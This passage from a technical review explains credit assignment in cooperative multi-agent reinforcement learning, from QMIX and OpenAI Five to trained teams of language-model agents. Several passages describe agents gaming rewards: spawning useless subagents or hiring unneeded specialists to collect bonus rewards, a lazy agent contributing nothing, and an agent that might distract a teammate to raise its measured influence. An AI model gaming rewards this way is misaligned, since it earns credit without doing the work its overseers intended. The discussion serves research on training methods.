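An additive split cannot represent every task. If both agents in the climbing game play at random, the best additive fit predicts a payoff of −9.2 when both play A, where the true payoff is 11, and 8.8 when both play C, where it is 5. Agents that act on these values choose C, as ordinary independent learners do at first.

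QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a second network that mixes the individual values. The mixing can be non-linear, but raising one agent's value can never lower the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \tilde Q_i} \ge 0$$

As Kapoor and colleagues explain, the way QMIX combines the agents' values lets each agent maximise the team's predicted value by choosing its own highest-valued action. It also limits what QMIX can represent. In the climbing game, A is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays A and its worst if agent 2 plays B, so no single ranking of agent 1's actions fits both cases.

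### Dropping the teammates an agent does not affect

Partial reward decoupling removes noise from an agent's update by leaving out the rewards of teammates whose future rewards the agent's current action can't affect. For example, if nothing the keeper does now can change the striker's future reward, the striker's goals only add noise to the keeper's credit. Kapoor and colleagues added this to MAPPO and called the result PRD-MAPPO.

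Their method needs to know which teammates each agent affects. They train a critic to predict every agent's individual reward using attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each of the other agents. If the critic gives the keeper almost no weight when predicting the striker's reward, the program concludes that the keeper does not affect the striker. The error term from which PPO builds agent i's advantage becomes

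$$\delta_{i,t} = \sum_{j\in R_i(s_t)} r_t^{(j)} + \gamma V_i(s_{t+1},\mathbf{u}^{-i}_{t+1}) - V_i(s_t,\mathbf{u}^{-i}_t)$$

Here Rᵢ is the set of agents that agent i can affect, including itself, and Vᵢ is a second critic's prediction of that group's future reward. A "soft" version keeps all the rewards but multiplies each one by its attention weight.

In the jump example, suppose an agent has 100 teammates who score independently, and its useful action helps only one of them. Dropping the other 99 from the agent's update cuts the noise from 2.5 to 0.25 and leaves the useful push at 0.005, so learning is as easy as with one teammate. But the critic chooses which teammates to keep based on the situation, before it accounts for the agent's action. If the agent could have helped the striker but jumped instead, the striker's goals stay in its update and the jump still gets false credit.

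Kapoor and colleagues compared the method with MAPPO, COMA, QMIX and others on seven tasks, including three StarCraft-style battles, with five runs each. The soft version did best on every task except Pressure Plate, where QMIX beat it. In a collision-avoidance task, 24 agents in three teams lost points only for hitting teammates. The trained critic correctly gave noticeable weight only to agents on the same team.

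They also measured the noise directly. Every 1,000 episodes, they used the current policies to collect 100 separate batches of data and calculated both methods' gradients from each batch. Both calculations used the same policies, so differences in skill could not affect the comparison. In three tasks, PRD-MAPPO generally avoided the spikes in gradient variance that MAPPO showed. This is good evidence that the method makes credit less noisy, but it does not show which habits the noise would have produced.

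Kapoor and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it has little to drop when every agent affects most of the others. It also needs a separate reward for each agent. For tasks with only a shared reward, they divide the team's return among the agents in proportion to the attention each one receives, then apply the same method. This version also beat MAPPO, but attention is only a rough guide to contribution. If the keeper always received 20% of the attention, its share would be 0.2 after every goal and 0 otherwise, whoever scored. This would scale down the shared reward without changing its ratio of signal to noise.

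### Mixing individual and team rewards

When a game does record who earned what, the designers can simply pay each agent more for its own successes. Berner and colleagues did this for OpenAI Five with a setting they called team spirit, written τ:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward, and ρ̄ is the average of the five heroes' rewards. At τ = 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1, all five receive the average. Even at τ = 0, the heroes share some rewards, because Berner and colleagues credited some events, such as winning or destroying a tower, to every hero.

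The heroes were ultimately meant to play for the team, but a lower τ made the gradient less noisy, which gave each hero clearer feedback while it was learning to fight. The original training run raised τ from 0.3 to 1. A later run, called Rerun, began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days and matched the original's skill before a planned final increase to 1.

The table shows the trade-off for five players who each earn 1 for a goal they score themselves. The figures in the variance column hold if the players' own rewards are independent and have equal variance. The last column applies to a player choosing between shooting and passing.

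| Team spirit | Reward for own goal | Reward for a teammate's goal | Share of reward variance from teammates | A pass pays if the teammate is likelier to score by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | Never pays |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 2% | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 10% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 44% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 1 |

A low setting removes nearly all the noise from teammates, so a useless jump gets little credit for their goals. But it also makes players selfish. At 0.8, a player with a 30% chance of scoring would shoot rather than pass to a teammate with a 60% chance. Foerster and colleagues raise the same objection to individual rewards in general, saying that they often fail to encourage agents to sacrifice for the team.

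In a smaller experiment on early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first. Settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and agents trained at 0.5 reached intermediate skill fastest. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but the experiment did not run long enough to show this.

Individual rewards can also add noise. During Rerun, the heroes' skill fell when they began using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. This did not happen in the original run. Berner and colleagues suggest this was because they had added the item only after team spirit reached 1. At lower settings, the item changing hands may have made each hero's reward harder to predict.

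### Crediting groups of agents

COMA asks what one agent contributed while its teammates' actions stay fixed, but some rewards depend on several agents acting together. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of three agents carrying a fridge while one of them also carries a backpack. Their method, MACA, combines three baselines:

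$$b_i = \psi_1\,b^{\text{joint}} + \psi_2\,b_i^{\text{individual}} + \psi_3\,b_i^{\text{group}}$$

The joint baseline averages the critic's prediction over everyone's possible actions, as MAPPO does. The individual baseline averages over agent i's actions, as COMA does. The group baseline averages over the actions of agent i and any teammates that the critic's attention strongly links to it. The weights ψ add up to 1 and depend on the situation. A separate search procedure adjusts them to make each policy update improve the team's results as much as possible.

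None of the three baselines depends on the action agent i took, so with an exact critic the average update is the same whichever mix the program uses. The method can still change the noise in the updates and how readily the policy commits to an action. In the jump example, it adds noise compared with COMA. If the three weights are equal and the group includes the striker, the jump gets a credit of 0.33 after a goal, compared with 0.5 from MAPPO's baseline and 0 from COMA's.

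MACA did far better than COMA in experiments. Zhao and Xie implemented all the methods in the same PPO training program and tested them on eleven StarCraft tasks, with five runs each. Six of the tasks come from SMACv2, a newer benchmark with more randomness. "PPO with sum" and "PPO with mixing" use value splits like those of VDN and QMIX. The table shows average win rates on five of the tasks.

| Task | MACA | MAPPO | Independent PPO | PPO with mixing | PPO with sum | COMA |
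|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 marines a side | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 25.0% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.0% | 75.2% | 78.0% | 24.5% | 67.0% | 0.9% |
| Protoss, 10 a side (SMACv2) | 75.8% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| Terran, 10 a side (SMACv2) | 75.0% | 40.0% | 34.7% | 37.6% | 33.1% | 2.5% |
| Zerg, 10 a side (SMACv2) | 62.9% | 39.8% | 21.8% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 1.0% |

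MACA also had a more powerful critic, but that explains little of its lead. With the same critic and only the joint baseline, MACA won 79.2% of games with five marines against six and 55.8% in the Protoss battle, close to MAPPO's results. With only the individual baseline, which handles the useless jump perfectly, it won 0.9% and 0.3%.

### When the critic learns the wrong lesson

The jump example assumes an exact critic, and the individual baseline's poor results show how much that assumption matters. COMA computes credit as the difference between two of the critic's predictions, so the actual reward affects the policy only through what the critic has learned. The mistaken critic described earlier, which predicts more goals after a jump than after standing still, would therefore make the jump more likely after every match, and the error would not show up as noise in the updates.

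A critic can easily learn such an error. Suppose it learns from 100 matches, and the agent jumps in half of them. Even if jumping does nothing, the share of matches with a goal will typically differ by about 0.1 between the two groups. A critic whose only input is the agent's action may attribute this difference to jumping, an apparent effect five times as large as that of the useful action, because of the same coincidence that would have misled the policy without a critic.

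The critic has an advantage because its input includes the teammates' actions. If only shots to the left score, and the input includes the direction of the striker's shot, the critic can attribute the goals to the shots, leaving little to attribute to the jump. This does not help when goals depend on lucky bounces that the critic cannot observe. The critic also has to learn the effects of many more combinations of actions, most of which rarely occur.

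It is unclear whether errors like these caused COMA's failure in StarCraft. Zhao and Xie cite another suggested cause, relative overgeneralization, which the climbing game illustrates. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues had reported much better results in their own StarCraft battles, where COMA significantly outperformed other multi-agent actor-critic methods and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battle. The later studies used different tasks and stronger competitors.

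### How well plain PPO does

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* is the best-known challenge to elaborate credit assignment. It compared QMIX with MAPPO and with independent PPO, in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. Neither PPO method estimates each agent's contribution to the team's reward. The researchers trained the agents on 23 StarCraft maps for up to 10 million steps, with six runs per method, and tuned QMIX as thoroughly as PPO. They tested MAPPO with either a full description of the battle as input to the critic or one without repeated information.

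With the shorter description, MAPPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on every map. The gap was large on some of the hardest maps. With six agents against eight opponents, MAPPO won 88.3% of battles, independent PPO 84.4% and QMIX 9.4%. With 27 against 30, the win rates were 93.8%, 69.5% and 39.1%.

QMIX came out ahead in four comparisons:

| Map | PPO method | PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
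| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | MAPPO, full description | 63.3% | 82.8% |
| MMM | MAPPO, full description | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 10m_vs_11m | Independent PPO | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| MMM2 | Independent PPO | 86.7% | 87.5% |

Only the first gap is large, and results on that map varied widely between runs. In six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%.

Results in the card game Hanabi are more mixed. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and the team shares a score. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.0 points and VDN 23.8. With five, VDN's additive split averaged 21.3, ahead of the 20.8 for independent PPO with its local critics. Giving PPO's critic more information, as MAPPO does, helped more, raising the average to 23.0.

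QMIX and PPO differ in many ways besides credit assignment, so these results cannot show that splitting the team's value is useless. Zhao and Xie's comparison isolates credit assignment better because every method used the same PPO program. In their tests, the additive split did worse than MAPPO on all eleven tasks, and the mixing network did better than MAPPO on only three. But MACA's large lead in SMACv2 shows that plain PPO can be improved on when battles are more random.

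As in the batch-size studies, win rates are a poor measure of superstition, because a useless jump that carries no penalty does not change how often the team wins. The plot of values in Fetch and the attention weights in the collision task are more relevant, but they show what the networks predicted, not which useless actions the agents had learned. None of these studies reports how often the team's reward stays the same when one agent's favourite action is replaced. Researchers could count this by replaying matches after training in the simulator that difference rewards require.

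## Teams of language models trained on one reward

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, and each token, or word fragment, is an action. A team of such agents can write millions of tokens before the training program scores the attempt. Many training programs give all of those tokens the same credit, so a useless message in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the message that solved the problem.

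### One number for every token

Suppose three agents must fix a program that calculates delivery dates. One agent assigns the work. Another finds that the program ignores leap years and corrects the error. The third posts a message that the colour scheme looks fine, and nobody acts on it. The program passes its tests, and the team earns a reward of 1.

To turn this reward into an advantage, the training program compares it with the rewards from other attempts at the same task. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

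$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This method needs no critic. The update from the attempt is

$$g_i=A_i\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid c_{k,t})$$

Here y is the token that agent k wrote at position t, and c is the text in the agent's context when it wrote that token. The advantage is flat because it varies by attempt but not by agent or token.

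If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.58. The leap-year correction and the remark about the colour scheme therefore both get 1.73.

The other attempts may cancel this out. Suppose posting the remark is a single choice, and the third agent is equally likely to post it or not. If it posts the remark in exactly 8 of a group's 16 attempts, the number of successes among those 8 depends on chance.

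| Successes with the remark | Failures with the remark | Chance | Average push on the remark's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 5 | 24.6% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 43.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 24.6% | −0.14 |
| 0 | 8 | 3.8% | −0.29 |

The pushes average zero, like those on the keeper's useless jump, but 28% of such groups make the remark more likely and another 28% make it less likely.

Comparing attempts at the same task removes one source of false credit. If the third agent mostly posted its remark on easy tasks, a baseline averaged over all tasks would give the remark credit for the tasks being easy. With a group-relative advantage, the baseline is also higher on easy tasks. Differences between attempts can still produce false credit, such as whether a teammate happened to notice the leap years.

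Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more credit. When half of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. When only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a useless message in that attempt gets almost four times as much credit.

### Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a flat advantage in large teams. The researchers, at the company General Reasoning, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run what they call organisations. One agent, the CEO, reads the task and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The program adds up all the agents' rewards, calculates one advantage, and applies it to every token any agent wrote. Each agent's update excludes text it only read, such as a teammate's message.

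All nine agents use the same weights and differ only in the text they have read, so a habit that training reinforces in one agent can spread to the others. Sharing weights also gives each update more examples of the habit. But examples from the same attempt all depend on one outcome, so they provide less evidence about whether the habit helps than examples from separate attempts.

Training covered 147 environments, ranging from software projects to simulated trading. In most of them, the program used groups of 16 attempts at the same task and dropped any group whose attempts all earned the same reward. The batch for each update grew from 200 groups (3,200 attempts) to as many as 900 (14,400 attempts). The time limit for each attempt rose from two hours to just over five. A fifth of the attempts used a single agent.

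Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Both averages cover four team sizes, including a single agent, so the increase does not measure improvement in teamwork alone. Scores rose on 12 of the benchmarks, with the largest gain on a test of research reports, from 34.7% to 54.8%.

After training, organisations with up to eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. They did worse on some coding tests. Much of the advantage came from writing more. On the benchmarks where teams helped, a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long.

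These results show that a team can learn useful behaviour from a flat advantage, but not that training credited the right messages.

Zarov and colleagues say that getting the method to work required large batches. They also say that even 900 groups remained below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches help much less. They give three reasons why the gradient is so noisy:

- **Long attempts:** One outcome determines the credit for up to millions of tokens, many of which may have nothing to do with it.
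- **Several agents:** A flat advantage can give an agent too much or too little credit for its part in the result.
- **Many environments:** Each kind of task gets only a small share of the batch.

The program sampled more often from environments where scores were changing quickly. If it had sampled all 147 environments equally, a batch of 200 groups would have averaged fewer than two groups per environment, and a batch of 900 about six.

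They did not measure superstition. Like Ubisoft, they used large batches without comparing batch sizes, so their results don't show whether large batches helped. They also did not train a single-agent model on the same environments with the same amount of computing, which would have helped separate the effect of team training from that of training in general.

### Blame that stays with one step

The advantage from the task was flat, but Zarov and colleagues penalized faulty tool calls only where they occurred. When a call produced an error, each token of that step received a penalty of 0.05. When a call was too badly formed for the program to read, each token of the faulty turn received a penalty of 0.1. The program can identify exactly which step failed, so a teammate who was writing something else at the time need not be penalized.

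Other rules removed text from the update. If an agent repeated the same phrase at least 20 times over 300 or more tokens, the program did not train on that agent's tokens, so the repetition could not gain credit from a teammate's success. Unlike action masking, this rule does not stop the agent from writing the phrase.

Two more rules were meant to stop agents from doing too little. In several environments where rewards could be negative, the program left zero-reward attempts out of training, because they can look good next to attempts that lost points and would have encouraged inaction. The program also penalised a CEO that hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. This penalty could encourage unnecessary hiring, but that would be reward hacking rather than superstition, because the extra hires really would avoid the penalty.

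### Habits without a test

Several habits became much more common as Avalon-M1 trained. The most conspicuous was agents reacting to messages with a thumbs-up emoji, which rose from about 0.5 times per attempt to about 8. Longer attempts probably explain only part of this sixteenfold rise, since the time limit grew by a factor of only about 2.5.

Zarov and colleagues interpret many of these reactions as showing that an agent has read a message, which could be useful if it saves the sender from asking again. The reactions could also be a superstition that spread because successful teams happened to use them. To find out, researchers could disable reactions in the trained teams and see whether scores fall. As with the keeper's jump, the result could depend on whether the teammates had time to adapt.

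Peer review raises the same question, although its use is more obvious. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much such practices contribute to performance.

They compared the rewards of teams that spent more or less time coordinating. Among attempts at the same task, teams that spent almost no time coordinating, or more than 40% of their time, did worse than average. But teams may coordinate more when an attempt is going badly, so this is only an association. A flat advantage also relies on association, so it would reinforce coordination in successful attempts whether or not the coordination had helped.

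### A lazy agent in a team of two

Giving every turn in an attempt the same advantage worked poorly in a study of two-agent teams. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ReMA, an earlier training method for mathematics that assigns advantages this way. The agents take turns, with one planning the solution and checking progress while the other does the calculations.

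The agent that was supposed to calculate often wrote nothing or just summarised the planner's message. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by making the model ignore one of that agent's messages and recording how much the probabilities for the next message changed. The calculating agent's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell toward zero, while the planner's grew.

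The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of model.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, flat advantage (ReMA) | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, Zhang and colleagues' method | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Training the pair with ReMA helped on average, but less than training a single agent. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the smaller model's score fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems. Asking the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%.

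A flat advantage rewards a blank message whenever the planner succeeds without help. But Zhang and colleagues attribute lazy agents mainly to a rule that divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. With an advantage of 1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/6 in a six-turn attempt. Attempts with lazy agents tended to be shorter, so each turn got more credit when those attempts succeeded.

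This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule also penalises short failures less than long ones, but their formula penalises short failures more. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the short attempt and −1/6 in the long one. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, and no more often than the group's average, the extra credit for short successes and the extra blame for short failures cancel out.

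When they put the rule back into their own method, the smaller model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.34 to 47.85. Their method also measures each message's influence, averages it over similar messages in other attempts, and adds the result to the message's advantage. Without this addition, the score fell to 45.31.

However, a misleading message can influence what a teammate writes next without improving the answer. An agent could therefore increase its influence by distracting its teammate, although the reward for the final answer would discourage this if it led to mistakes.

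### Training only the orchestrator

Another way to avoid crediting the wrong agent is to train only one. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator, a model that divides a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them at the same time. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their weights stay frozen while the orchestrator learns. Training treats their answers as information the orchestrator receives, much like search results, rather than as actions to reinforce.

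The Kimi Team says it froze the subagents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous because a correct or wrong final answer does not show which subagents did their jobs well.

Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning superstitions from the team's reward, but also from learning to work together. The orchestrator can still learn useless habits, because if it creates a subagent that contributes nothing and the task succeeds, the reward also credits the decision to create that subagent. The subagents' successes and mistakes still add noise to the orchestrator's reward.

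An orchestrator trained only on the task's reward could settle into doing all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". To prevent this, the team added a reward for creating subagents. The orchestrator could then earn this reward by creating many subagents with no meaningful work, so the team added another for subtasks that the subagents finished. The team gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero during training.

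Training also limited the time a task could take, measured in "critical steps":

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

At each stage t, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes the measure as a credit signal that penalises unnecessary parallel work. But under the formula, a fourth subagent that spends five steps on something useless leaves the total at 31. The measure therefore rewards a division of labour that saves time, but does not penalise useless work by a subagent that finishes before the slowest one.

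On tasks that involve searching many sources, the team of agents scored 79.0% on an accuracy measure called F1, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison does not show whether freezing the subagents worked better than training them.

### Removing an agent or replacing a message

Language-model teams make it easier to ask what would have happened otherwise, because a program can often run the same conversation again with one part changed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied the idea behind difference rewards to a team of two. A "thinker" writes down its reasoning, and a "solver" reads it and answers. To credit the thinker, the program also has the solver answer alone:

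$$\Delta = R_{\text{together}}-R_{\text{solver alone}}$$

If the solver succeeds both with and without the thinker, the thinker gets zero reward. Under a shared reward, it would have received what Li and colleagues call a "spurious positive update". They cannot remove the solver in the same way because no model would be left to answer, so the solver's reward combines the results with and without the thinker.

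The table compares accuracy on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of competition problems, after training with group-relative advantages.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
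| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The gains on MATH500 are small but consistent. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 points and large swings are less surprising. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on MATH500 with counterfactual credit, scoring 84.4% compared with 87.0%. The counterfactual method also used extra compute, and Li and colleagues did not give the comparison method the same amount.

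The solver's second answer is a new random sample, so this method has the same weakness as a difference reward whose replay redraws the chance events. A useless thinker receives zero credit on average, but it still receives false credit or blame on individual attempts.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than of a particular message, and changes what its teammates read. Their method, C3, keeps the agent but replaces the message. The program returns to the moment before the agent wrote it, samples several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

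This comparison has no systematic error if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. It may be biased if, for example, the agents use a live website whose earlier state the program cannot restore.

Random error remains, because the teammates may do better or worse each time the program reruns the task. With n alternatives and c reruns of each, the variance of one message's credit is

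$$\frac{\sigma^2\,n}{c\,(n-1)}$$

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. If the team succeeds half the time whatever the message, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and four reruns each, a useless message then typically gets a credit of about 0.29 above or below zero. The formula has no term for the number of agents, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it in teams with 2 to 10 decision points. But σ² includes the randomness of any teammates who act after the message, so their behaviour still matters.

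Chen and colleagues also checked the credit itself, which is more direct evidence than a team's final score. They compared each method's rankings of alternative messages in a two-agent team with rankings from 16 reruns. C3 with four reruns had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two separate sets of 16 reruns agreed at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best possible result.

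In a two-agent team, C3 also scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than a method based on shared group rewards, averaged over five training runs. Its main drawback is the number of reruns it needs. A budget of eight reruns per task allows four alternatives at each of two decision points, but fewer than two at each of five, which is too few to compare. Rerunning every message would take far longer in Avalon-M1, where a single attempt can last for hours.

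### Needless searches that leave the answer correct

The closest measurements of superstition in language models come from single agents. *Spurious Tool Use* defines a needless tool call by two conditions. An irrelevant cue in the question makes the agent much more likely to use the tool, and using the tool does not improve its chance of success:

$$\pi(T\mid x,a)\gg\pi(T\mid x),\qquad P(R=1\mid x,T)\le P(R=1\mid x,\text{another choice})$$

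Here x is the question, a is the cue and T is the tool. The call need not do harm to meet the definition, and training may not remove a needless search if the final answer is still right.

The researchers trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for a Python program. In each experiment they added one cue, such as a made-up web-index label, to all the factual questions. After training, they tested the agents on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

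| Cue during training | Search rate on harder problems, with and without cue | Search rate on school problems, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The web-index label increased needless searches on school problems by 39.2 percentage points, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower, so a test that checked only the answers would hardly have revealed the extra searches. With the instruction about tags, accuracy on these problems was 11.8 points lower. Searches cannot explain the whole drop, because the agent searched on only 9.5% of the problems.

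Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems caused no comparable increase in needless Python calls. The researchers suggest that an agent has to learn to use a tool well before it can link the tool to a false cue. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the researchers added programming cues to the factual questions.

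Searching helped these agents answer the factual questions during training, unlike the jump, which never helps. Their mistake was to rely on the label when deciding whether to search, like the agent in Suau's corridor that relied on its location instead of checking for the key. Because searching was useful in training, the experiments do not show how often training rewards a search that was needless from the start.

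The remedy was to have another language model judge each tool call separately. It read the question and the call, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

The judge's decision was easy because a school mathematics problem rarely needs a web search. Judging a message in a team would be harder, because whether a reminder about leap years is necessary depends on what the other agents already know and what they would have done without it.
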